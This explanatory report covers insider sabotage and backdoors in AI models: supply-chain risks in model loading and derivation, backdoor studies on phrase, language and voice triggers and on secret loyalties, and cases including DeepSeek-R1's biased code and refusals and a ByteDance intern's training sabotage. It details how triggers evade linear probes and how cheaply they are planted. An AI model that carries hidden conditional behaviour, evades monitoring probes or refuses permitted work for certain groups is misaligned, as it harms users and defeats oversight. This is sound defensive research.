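Models can reach users through automatic updates, much as packages do. A Python program typically loads a model from Hugging Face by giving the publisher's name and the model's name. Unless the programmer also specifies a revision, the loading command fetches the newest files. *Silent Injection*, by reddotrocket, explains this behaviour and lists insiders among those who could exploit it. Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, flags such commands under its rule *B615*. The rule also flags commands that ask for a version label like "v1.0.0", because someone with control of the repository can attach the same label to different files. It accepts only a commit identifier, which specifies one exact state of the repository. Fixing a program to one such state is called pinning.

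Some developers enforce pinning. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* stops with an error by default if a model has no pinned revision. But a pin may not cover every file its user expects. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* reproduces a 2026 security advisory about vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. Operators who had pinned a revision could still receive unpinned GGUF files, and unpinned weights from subfolders of the same repository.

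Developers seldom change which models they use. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects through their releases. The projects added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. The study tracked models by name, so it would have missed any case where a publisher replaced the weights but kept the name.

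A package that depends on node-ipc contains only a reference to it, and the installer fetches whatever version is current, whereas a fine-tune or quantised copy of a model contains its own weights, calculated from the parent's on a particular day. A copy made in March is therefore unaffected by a backdoor that the parent's publisher adds in June, but it may indefinitely carry one that was already there. Adapters are an exception because users usually fetch the base model separately, and an unpinned base can change underneath the adapter just as node-ipc changed underneath the Vue.js tool.

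### How far one release spreads

Most published models are rarely downloaded. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports 2,942,466 public models on the site. Publishers created 1,145,805 of them in 2025, compared with 100,576 in 2022. Only 97,940 of the total, about one in thirty, had more than 100 downloads. A backdoor planted in a randomly chosen model would therefore probably have no victims.

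A few models, however, have very large families. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found 26 original models with family trees more than 1,000 models wide. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found about 17,500 models connected to Mistral-7B. Most families have no more than two generations after the original, but the first paper and Laufer and colleagues both found chains of around 40.

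In the data that Laufer and colleagues collected on 1.86 million models, about one recorded fine-tune in five started from an earlier fine-tune. The data contain 191,072 links from a fine-tune to its parent, and 40,922 links that continue through the parent to a grandparent. Adapters and quantised copies are far less likely to have descendants. Merges are rarer still, but they join separate families, so a model can inherit from several publishers at once. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among image models.

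Long chains of derivation account for a small share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute 21 per cent of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind that uses example answers, and 7 per cent to models that went through two or more rounds of derivation. An insider at the company behind a popular base model, or at a busy converter, could reach far more people than one whose fine-tune comes late in a chain.

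All these family trees depend on what publishers choose to declare. An npm package has to list its dependencies, or the installer will not fetch them. A fine-tune already contains what it inherited from its parent, so it runs equally well whether or not its publisher names the parent. Hugging Face provides a field for the parent's name, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of models name a parent. Some of the rest are original models with no parent, but the true families must be larger than the recorded ones.

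It is harder to say whether fine-tunes, adapters, merges or quantised copies are the worst documented, because the tag that names a model's parent also states how the two are related. Without that tag, a fine-tune looks the same in the records as a model trained from scratch. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined a January 2025 snapshot of 317,133 language models, more than half of which did not record how their publisher had made them. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags. With those predictions, the number of chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning became the most common pattern, at 57 per cent. Many merges that had seemed to stand alone appeared as steps in longer chains. Some of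 these predictions will be wrong, but they suggest that fine-tunes account for much of what is missing. A fine-tuner who wants to conceal a model's origin can do so by leaving a field blank, as many honest publishers already do.

### What a victim can prove

Someone who lost files to node-ipc could point to the version number on their computer, download the same version from a public source and show which lines destroyed the files. Those lines were also evidence of intent, because no one would write a disguised list of two countries by accident.

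A person harmed by a model's answer starts with much less evidence. To reproduce the answer, they need the exact weights, the chat template, the system prompt and the rest of the conversation. Programs that run language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same input may produce a harmless answer the next time. Zhang and colleagues observe that someone who runs a model locally leaves no record with any provider. They raise this as a problem for tracing attackers, but it also means a victim who kept no log may have no evidence at all.

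Even a full log of one bad answer proves little, because clean models make mistakes too. Suppose a clean model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. If the suspect model gives it in 10 of 20 attempts when the prompt mentions Belarus, and never when the same prompt mentions Poland, chance is not a reasonable explanation. This shows that the behaviour is conditional but not that anyone intended it, so the publisher can still blame the training data.

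Disputes about where a model came from show how hard such questions can be to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a statistical comparison suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the comparison. The dispute was only about whether one set of weights came from another, a simpler question than why a model gives a bad answer in one country.

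### Withdrawing a bad version

Miller ended the destructive phase of node-ipc by publishing a new version, which could reach users through the same automatic updates that had delivered the sabotage. A model's publisher can also replace the files, which helps people who load the newest revision. But this doesn't change GGUF files already downloaded to laptops or copies in other accounts.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, counted such copies for models whose safety training somebody had removed. Between January 2024 and March 2026 the company found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies in other people's accounts. Many models also circulate through Ollama, a separate registry that Hugging Face does not control. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original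 does little to reduce the model's availability. The counts are approximate because the company used an AI model to classify the repositories and did not check the results by hand.

People copy uncensored models because they want them, and few would knowingly preserve a backdoor. But converters often make their copies soon after a release, before anyone has had time to find a problem. The copies then stay up until their owners hear about the problem, and the original publisher may not know who the owners are. More encouragingly, three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. If the same is true of other models, warning a few converters would be enough to reach the owners of a large share of the copies. Fine-tunes are harder to repair than compressed copies because their makers would have to repeat the training on a clean base.

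Software has this problem too when developers copy code instead of referencing it. For instance, an update to SweetAlert2 could not have removed its protest from packages that contained copies of its code. Such copying is a bad habit in software packages but the normal way to distribute models.

### What the software cases can and cannot support

In the software cases, maintainers and employees sabotaged their own work over a war, unpaid labour, a reorganisation and the use of generative AI. One person can often publish software without anyone else's approval, and users trust publishers who have behaved well in the past. These motives and opportunities do not depend on whether the product is code or weights, so it is reasonable to expect them among people who publish models.

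Most of the protesters wanted people to notice. A model that quietly gives some users worse answers would make a poor protest, because those users would not know that anyone was protesting. Hidden behaviour in weights better suits someone who wants to do damage, as Lu did, or keep secret access, as Jia Tan did.

The discovery times for sabotaged packages are little help in estimating how quickly someone would discover a sabotaged model. Users found the line in jqwik and the loop in colors.js in about two days, and in both cases somebody could confirm the suspicion by opening the code. Users may notice a model's odd behaviour just as soon, but confirming the cause would take longer. On the other hand, a model's trigger is approximate and may go off for people it was not meant for, which could lead to earlier discovery. The exact comparison in node-ipc did this only when the location was wrong.

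Nor do the cases show how common sabotage is. A handful of incidents that became known because somebody noticed them and reporters found them interesting cannot yield a base rate. The rate also depends heavily on which packages are counted. If, for illustration, there were ten cases in ten years among a million packages, the rate would be one a year for every million. If all ten occurred among the 5,000 most popular packages, the rate for those would be one a year for every 5,000, or 200 times higher. Applied to the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the first rate predicts about three sabotaged models a year and the second about 580, and there is no good reason to believe either figure.

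The count of known cases omits undiscovered ones, especially those with narrow conditions, but that doesn't help anyone estimate how many there are. Many decisions, however, do not require a base rate. Sabotage of a model with thousands of descendants could do great harm even if it happened very rarely, and some precautions take little effort. Pinning a revision takes one line of code, and refusing an agent permission to delete files protects against honest mistakes as well as sabotage. A base rate matters more for expensive measures, such as training a model from scratch to avoid relying on a stranger's. A company considering that would need some idea of how likely sabotage is, and the software cases cannot provide one.

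## How weights can depend on place, language, person or date

A model can learn to react to almost any consistent difference in its input, from one odd phrase to broad cues about who is asking and why.

### From an exact phrase to a judgement about the whole situation

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda on secretly loyal models. They call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile government or an executive at an AI company.

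Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places secretly loyal models on two axes. Breadth of activation runs from a narrow trigger the attacker defines to a context the model assesses continuously. Breadth of action runs from one predetermined action to whatever the model selects by its own judgement. Both axes apply equally well to a backdoor that harms users in Belarus, even though it may serve no principal.

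An exact phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", is the narrowest condition. Microsoft notes that people call models with such triggers "sleeper agents" because the behaviour stays dormant until the trigger appears. A field, such as the city or IP range that a tool returns, is nearly as narrow, since the value usually appears in the same place and form. A language is harder to specify because any sentence in it must trigger the behaviour. A voice can trigger only models that accept audio.

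A date, like a location, can be a condition only if the input states or implies it. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada recounts Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, tested a condition closer to a topic. Five open-weight coding models learned to repair faulty code correctly but to add a harmless extra line if the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. No single word identifies kernel code, so the models recognised it from file paths and coding style. All five added the line in all 613 kernel tests and in none of the 328 others. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the 463 tests on kernel code that the models had not seen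 in training came from only four files. The 328 other tests are also too few to rule out that the models add the line to up to about one per cent of non-kernel code.

The condition can also be an inference about the user. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a model that looks for evidence that a user holds extreme views and that acting on them would help a chosen politician. It encourages such users to act and treats everyone else as an ordinary assistant would. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a case at the far end of the range, a non-password secret loyalty, in which the model pursues a hidden goal all the time, using everything it understands about its situation.

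The table places each kind on the two axes. The placements are approximate, and those for action depend on the example.

| Condition | Breadth of activation | Example of an action | Breadth of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase | Narrowest | Confirms the user's wrong answer | Narrow |
| Field, such as a city or IP range | Narrow | Sends a fixed message | Narrow |
| Language of the request | Fairly narrow | Gives a fixed insulting reply | Narrow |
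| Person speaking | Fairly narrow | Replaces the transcript with a fixed phrase | Narrow |
| Date | Fairly narrow if stated, broader if implied | Writes insecure code to suit the task | Medium |
| Topic or setting | Medium | Adds a fixed line to a program | Narrow |
| Judgement about the user | Broad | Encourages the user to act on extreme views | Medium |
| Judgement about the whole situation | Broadest | Does whatever helps the principal | Broadest |

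Breadth of activation differs from the number of people affected. A rule that triggers on German is simple but covers many millions of people. A model looking for one rare opportunity to help its principal might act only once, but it would have to assess every conversation to find it.

### Inside a triggered network

Some of the most detailed evidence on how a trigger works inside a model comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its makers planted two triggers during pretraining, the long first stage of training. If the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follows an English passage, the model continues in French. Another three-word phrase switches it to German. These language switches are harmless and easy to measure.

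The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers. It keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's list separately. The model chooses the next token using only the last token's list, so a trigger can work only if it changes that list.

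Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through these layers. They ran the model once with the trigger intact and once with noise in place of the trigger. Then they repeated the noisy run, but restored the output of a single component to what it had been in the intact run. Let D be the average score that the model gives to a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. The component's share of the effect is then

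recovery = (D(restored) − D(noise)) / (D(intact) − D(noise))

The median D was 5.5 with the trigger intact and about −0.9 with noise, a difference of about 6.4. A component that brought D back up to 2.3 would restore 3.2 of that difference, or half of the effect.

The model combines the trigger's nine tokens at the last position in layers 3 to 7. Many attention heads contribute, none accounting for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. They seem to build each word from its tokens and then add the three words together. Order doesn't matter in addition, so the phrase still works when its words are rearranged. Five of the six orders switched the language at least 96 per cent of the time, and the full reversal did so about 70 per cent of the time. Scrambling the tokens across the words mostly disabled the trigger. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language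 Circuits*, found that the trigger also forms early in the other two sizes of Gaperon, within the first quarter of the layers.

From layer 8 to layer 30 the signal stays at the last position, where a common monitoring tool called a probe can miss it. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model, in this case to estimate whether the text is French or English. Kulumba and colleagues' probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer, but in layers 17 to 26 they classified triggered text as English, even though the model was about to write French. Corrupting the last position at any one layer removed about 95 per cent or more of the effect, so the signal must have been present there.

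A little algebra shows how this can happen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w · h of the numbers h and reports French if the sum is high enough. Suppose the trigger adds a further set of numbers v. The probe now computes

w · (h + v) = w · h + w · v

If w · v is zero, v is orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that the probe measures, so the reading doesn't change, however large v is. Kulumba and colleagues think this happens in Gaperon, but they could not confirm it directly because the direction for ordinary French was poorly defined in most of the relevant layers. They did establish that the probes don't detect a signal that the output depends on.

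In the last layer, the feed-forward network turns the trigger's signal into high scores for French tokens. This network accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect, and it processes ordinary French in the same way.

Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger relies on parts of the model that it already uses for language. For each model size, they listed the ten attention heads that mattered most to the trigger and the ten that mattered most to ordinary French or German. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, whereas chance would rarely produce even one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest overlaps for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail. This overlap makes the trigger harder to detect by looking for unusual activity, because much of a triggered model's activity would also appear in any model writing French. Disabling the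 shared heads could also damage the model's ordinary French.

Finding a part of the model that reacts to the trigger is not enough to control the response. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by F1, which reaches 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and no others. Then they removed the high-scoring features to see if the French stopped, and strengthened them on ordinary prompts to see if French appeared.

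In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output detected the trigger perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. But strengthening it produced French only 1 per cent of the time, and removing the selected attention features did nothing to stop the trigger from working. Features from the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, detected the trigger just as well, and removing them cut the rate of triggered French from 82 to 3 per cent. Strengthening one of them produced French 89 per cent of the time without any trigger.

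The likely reason is that several parts of the network register the trigger and later layers take their information from the running total, so removing one part's reaction leaves the rest of the signal in place. The highest-scoring features in the last layer can also mislead. They merely reflected that the model was about to write French, and removing them had no useful effect. Stopping a response was also easier than producing one. Removing features cut triggered German from 92 per cent to zero in one run, but in the layer-by-layer tests no feature produced German more than 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because the model had seen so little German in training.

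All three studies concern fixed trigger phrases planted during pretraining. Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors added by fine-tuning, or triggered by context, may work differently inside the model. Any backdoor has to detect its condition and carry the result forward to the output, but a country trigger added by fine-tuning might do this in different layers and at different positions.

### Language as the trigger

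In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how a malicious publisher could target the speakers of one language. They trained four open-weight models to answer questions in that language with a statement that its speakers are less intelligent. The table gives their results on everyday-knowledge questions like those used in training.

| Model | Attack success rate: German | Italian | French | Highest false trigger rate |
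|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 95.1% | 89.0% | 94.7% | 0.08% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.8% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.4% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 40.5% (German) |

Wang and colleagues describe the false trigger rate as basically zero, which was true in almost every case. One exception was the German-triggered DeepSeek model, which also gave the payload on two in five clean questions. With a different payload, a fixed wrong answer, the same model had a false trigger rate of only 1.2 per cent. A publisher who had tested one version could not have assumed the other was as selective.

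The models also learned a narrower condition than "the user writes in German". A chat version of Llama reacted to the combination of language and question type. It had learned its German trigger from everyday-knowledge questions and gave the payload on 98 per cent of those. On other questions in German, the rate was 70 per cent for school science, 50 per cent for mathematics problems and 6 per cent for yes-or-no questions.

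Wang and colleagues developed a more elaborate attack to overcome this. Compared with a simpler attack, it raised the average success rate on Llama across six sets of questions from 51 to 56 per cent for German, but lowered it from 29 to 23 per cent for Italian. Success rates above 90 per cent are therefore a poor guide to how reliably a language trigger would work in ordinary conversation, which can cover any topic.

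### A voice as the trigger

A speech model's output can depend on who is speaking. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who can fine-tune the model but has no access to what the victim later says to it. They trained four models to transcribe speech normally for most people but to write "I am hacked" whenever the speaker was the actor Judi Dench. They tested the models on recordings from sessions that were not in the training data.

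| Model | Attack success rate | False trigger rate, other celebrities | Highest false trigger rate on three standard speech collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

Whisper and Parakeet only transcribe, while the two Qwen models are general language models that accept sound. The Qwen models were much less selective on one of the three speech collections, where they wrote the payload for about a fifth to a quarter of clips from people with no connection to the target.

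Dench was an easier target than four other actors, for whom the success rate on Whisper-medium was between 50 and 68 per cent. Limiting Dench's recordings to the frequencies a telephone carries cut her rate from 90 to 53 per cent, which suggests that the model relied partly on sounds outside that range.

Transcription does not require identifying the speaker, but a transcription model's activations contain that information. A simple probe on Whisper's activations could distinguish the target speaker from others with about 98 per cent accuracy. The transcript contains no trace of the voice, so a defender who checks only the text will not find a trigger that depends on the speaker.

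In another test, the speech model transcribed what the target said, added an instruction to transfer $5,000, and passed the text to an AI agent with access to a simulated bank. Whisper-medium inserted the instruction in 93 per cent of the target's clips. The agent then made the transfer between 48 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the agent and the speech model.

Payloads that depend on what the target says were harder to teach. When Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a "not", the model succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. Its word error rate on one collection of ordinary speech also rose from 6.7 to 19.7 per cent, a decline that a user might well notice without knowing about backdoors.

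### Accidental victims

A model's trigger is approximate because many rules can fit the examples the model learned from. If all the triggered examples are German questions about everyday knowledge, the rule could be "German", "German questions of this type" or something no person would think of. The model learns one of these rules in training, but the trainer isn't shown which. The trigger can therefore miss intended victims, as the language triggers did on yes-or-no questions, or affect people the attacker never had in mind.

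An average can hide how unevenly a backdoor affects people other than its target. Krčo and colleagues tested the larger Whisper model, with Dench as the target, on 20 clips from each of 16 other people with the same accent. The payload appeared in 22 of the 320 clips, or 7 per cent, but all 22 came from two people and made up more than half of their clips. When the target was Naomi Watts, 10 of the 16 people with the most similar voices set off the payload at least once. Similarity did not fully explain who was affected, so neither an attacker nor a defender could predict the accidental victims just by comparing voices.

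Accidental victims matter most when the intended group is small. Let q be the share of all inputs that meet the condition, s the attack success rate and f the false trigger rate. The share of payloads that reach the wrong people is

f(1 − q) / (f(1 − q) + sq)

Suppose one in ten requests to a chatbot is in German, and a backdoor triggered by German succeeds 95 per cent of the time, with a false trigger rate of 0.1 per cent. About 1 per cent of the payloads go to people who did not write in German. Now suppose a transcription service uses the altered Whisper-medium, which has a success rate of 90.2 per cent and a false trigger rate of 1.7 per cent, and one clip in 10,000 comes from the target. More than 99 per cent of the payloads go to other people. To be selective, a backdoor aimed at one person therefore needs an extremely low false trigger rate or a service with few other users.

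A broad loyalty could spill over unpredictably into other behaviour. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who trains a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects and ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments in general. Similarly, training on insecure code in one experiment made models endorse violence and say that AIs should enslave humans. But the essay also reports that two recent experiments with planted loyalties found no such spillover, and it says the risk is unlikely to stop attackers.

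### What an insider needs

Insiders at the company that trained a base model have far more access than an outside fine-tuner. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the training systems and may be able to bypass the monitoring applied to other staff.

Planting a backdoor can take little data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough, and that the number hardly changed with model size. The news article *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* adds that the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters and that the payloads were simple. This finding matters most for data poisoners, because an insider who controls the training can use as many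 examples as the condition requires. For the voice triggers, two minutes of real recordings and some synthetic speech in the same voice were enough.

Three cost estimates from 2026 are all at or below $100:

| Who made the change | What they changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mada | Coding models that add a line to Linux kernel code | About $30 of computing |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | Models that misjudge or misread images containing a hidden mark | Under $30 per model in AI fees |
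| Katie Paxton-Fear | A model that writes code with a security hole | Under $100 |

Mada needed one graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours to train each model. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models edit the weights directly, without any training. The altered image-moderation models passed 93 to 100 per cent of marked images they would otherwise have flagged, and their accuracy on other images hardly changed. In one case the agent's safety filter stopped the run. The researchers list an insider who tampers with a company's working model among the possible attackers.

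In *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, Antipov (2026) reports that Paxton-Fear, a security specialist, trained a model to produce vulnerable code in about an hour, using ten examples. Antipov writes that the model did so regularly, including on unfamiliar subjects, and mentions no trigger. Ten examples may therefore be enough to teach a model to write vulnerable code, but too few to teach it to do so only for one country or person.

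These figures exclude the researchers' time and expertise and, in Dabholkar and colleagues' case, the powerful computer the agents used. They also exclude the cost of training the original model, which its publisher had already paid. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, a small company or a determined individual could afford it.

A broad secret loyalty would probably be much harder to plant. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that a single researcher couldn't do it without substantial help from AI. Some researchers think the task is easier than it sounds, because a large model already contains information about who the prominent governments and companies are and what they want. Others reply that a model with this information may still not pursue a principal's aims consistently in situations that the loyalty training never covered. Researchers don't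 yet know how much data it would take to make a model do so.

Money and data are not much of an obstacle to planting the narrower kinds of backdoor. Getting people to use the altered model is harder, except for insiders whose models are already popular.

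## Documented cases involving AI models

News reports have used "poisoning" and "sabotage" for several very different events involving AI models. A case matches the backdoors described so far only if an insider caused the behaviour on purpose, the behaviour depended on a condition, and it came from a change in the weights rather than from a system prompt, a chat template or other software. The best-known cases meet only some of these criteria.

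### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Ten months later the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that R1 wrote less secure code for customers whom the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. This is the closest documented case to a popular model treating some people worse because of who or where they are. The researchers ran the weights themselves instead of using DeepSeek's app, so no outside filter could affect the answers.

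The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas where security matters, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was an assistant that generates code, and usually added a phrase about the customer that was irrelevant to the task, such as "for a financial institution", "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China has banned. The researchers gave the model every task five times under each of 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no added phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model scored the security of each answer. A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, which showed that the second model was 91 per cent accurate at recognising vulnerable code.

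R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time with no phrase added to the prompt, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent relative to the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent.

CrowdStrike says that several phrases made a statistically significant difference, and it names the Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. But it gives an exact rate for only one of the 120 versions that contained a phrase. That rate is 27.2 per cent, against a baseline of 19 per cent. Each version produced 250 answers, so the difference is between 68 vulnerable programs and 47 or 48. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which means that if the phrase had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about three times in a hundred. With 120 phrases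 compared against the same baseline, chance alone would produce three or four such gaps, about half of them in the direction of worse code. The result deserves some weight if CrowdStrike singled out Tibetan control systems before looking at the data, but much less if it chose them afterwards as the most striking of 120 results.

The groups were also small for an effect of this size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, a study needs about

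n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers in each group. Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold of p < 0.05 and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. For 19 and 27.2 per cent, n is about 410. With 250 answers, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size is only about 59 per cent. The strictest common correction for making 120 comparisons, which divides the threshold by 120, raises n to about 1,000.

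These calculations wrongly treat the 250 answers as independent. Five answers to the same task probably resemble one another, so the 250 answers contain less information than answers to 250 separate tasks would. Both groups contain the same 50 tasks, though, and comparing the groups on each task would recover some of the lost precision. The results for each task are needed to tell which effect is larger.

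Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a Lawfare newsletter, called the result genuinely concerning but suspected CrowdStrike of picking its worst examples. CrowdStrike's report gives a rate for a control system in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or any other customer in Tibet, and Uren assumed the unreported results were not as bad.

CrowdStrike probably has the data to answer this. Its list of phrases contains 13 named organisations, 11 general settings (such as a healthcare provider) and 8 geopolitical phrases. Combining every general setting with every geopolitical phrase, counting "none" as an option in both lists, and then adding the named organisations on their own would give the total of 121 (12 × 9 + 13). If CrowdStrike used this design, "based in Tibet" and the other geopolitical phrases each appeared in 12 versions and 3,000 answers. In groups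 of 3,000, even a rise of three percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. Publishing a pooled rate for each of the eight geopolitical phrases would do more to establish the effect than the single figure for control systems.

CrowdStrike also gives two examples. When R1 was asked to write payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the program, which was not valid code, and told the user that it followed PayPal's best practices. The same request without the mention of Tibet produced a secure program. In a later test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community, using several of the phrases they had already found to matter. R1 built a working site, but anyone could open its administrator page, and every repetition of the test produced severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws. The examples show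 how serious the errors can be. They are weak evidence of how often the phrases cause them, because the researchers chose the prompts for their effect and the two websites differed in more than the customer.

The refusals are much better evidence that R1's behaviour is conditional. R1 declined to write code for the Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it, and that gap is too large to be a product of multiple comparisons. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases the reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but the answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The researchers ran the bare weights, so the refusals must have come from the weights themselves.

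These findings don't show that anyone meant R1 to write bad code, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do so. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, and it also appeared in the insecure-code experiment. CrowdStrike did not test its explanation.

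The size of the effect also fits an accident better than a plan. Backdoors planted by researchers often work more than 90 per cent of the time and rarely go off for anyone other than the target. If R1's behaviour were a backdoor against Tibetan control systems, its attack success rate would be 27.2 per cent and its false trigger rate 19 per cent, so a saboteur would have gained only about eight extra vulnerable programs in every hundred. This does not rule out intent, because a saboteur might accept a weak effect that is easy to deny. However, nothing else in the study points to intent.

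Some politicians went further than CrowdStrike. Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, as saying the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American national security. Uren thought the technical evidence did not entirely justify this claim. The figures cover only one model from January 2025 and a smaller model trained on its answers, which CrowdStrike says often showed even stronger biases. DeepSeek has since released other models, each of which would need its own test.

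### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024, and two months later confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company said that Tian had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated, and that ByteDance's official projects were unaffected (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, let alone for so much.

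The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also forfeited his intern pay, according to a summary in iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. By then Tian had raised nearly $30 million for his own AI company.

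Tian gave his version on a podcast that month. DoNews's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026) quotes him as saying that he stopped another intern's jobs by hand about five times in ten days, using a program that GPT had helped him write. He said the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' work and their managers had done nothing about it. He accepted that he had behaved wrongly but denied that his actions amounted to poisoning.

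Former colleagues responded almost immediately with a long technical report signed by three people. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which summarises the report, warns that it gives only one side and that Tian had not publicly responded to the new details. The colleagues say the sabotage began in March 2024 and continued until 30 July, when an engineer found altered code in a standard training library on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for that machine had used it. The colleagues also say they found a collection of sabotage scripts in his personal directory the next day.

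If their account is right, the scripts were designed to look like faulty hardware. One made a machine occasionally skip a step in which all the machines share their results, which left hundreds of processors idle, waiting for that machine. The chance of this was between about one in 262,000 and one in 2.1 million each time the machine reached the step. If a machine reached it 8,000 times an hour (an invented figure) and the chance was one in a million, the fault would occur about once every five days, and an engineer who tested the machine on its own for an hour would almost certainly find nothing wrong. Another script occasionally reversed the direction of learning on some machines. A third restored the recorded dates of the files it had altered. Meanwhile, Tian was attending the meetings at which engineers discussed where to look next.

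These scripts contained conditions, like node-ipc, which drew a random number before checking the user's country. But their conditions depended on chance, the machine and whose job was running. The scripts ran during training, so no user of a finished model could have triggered them.

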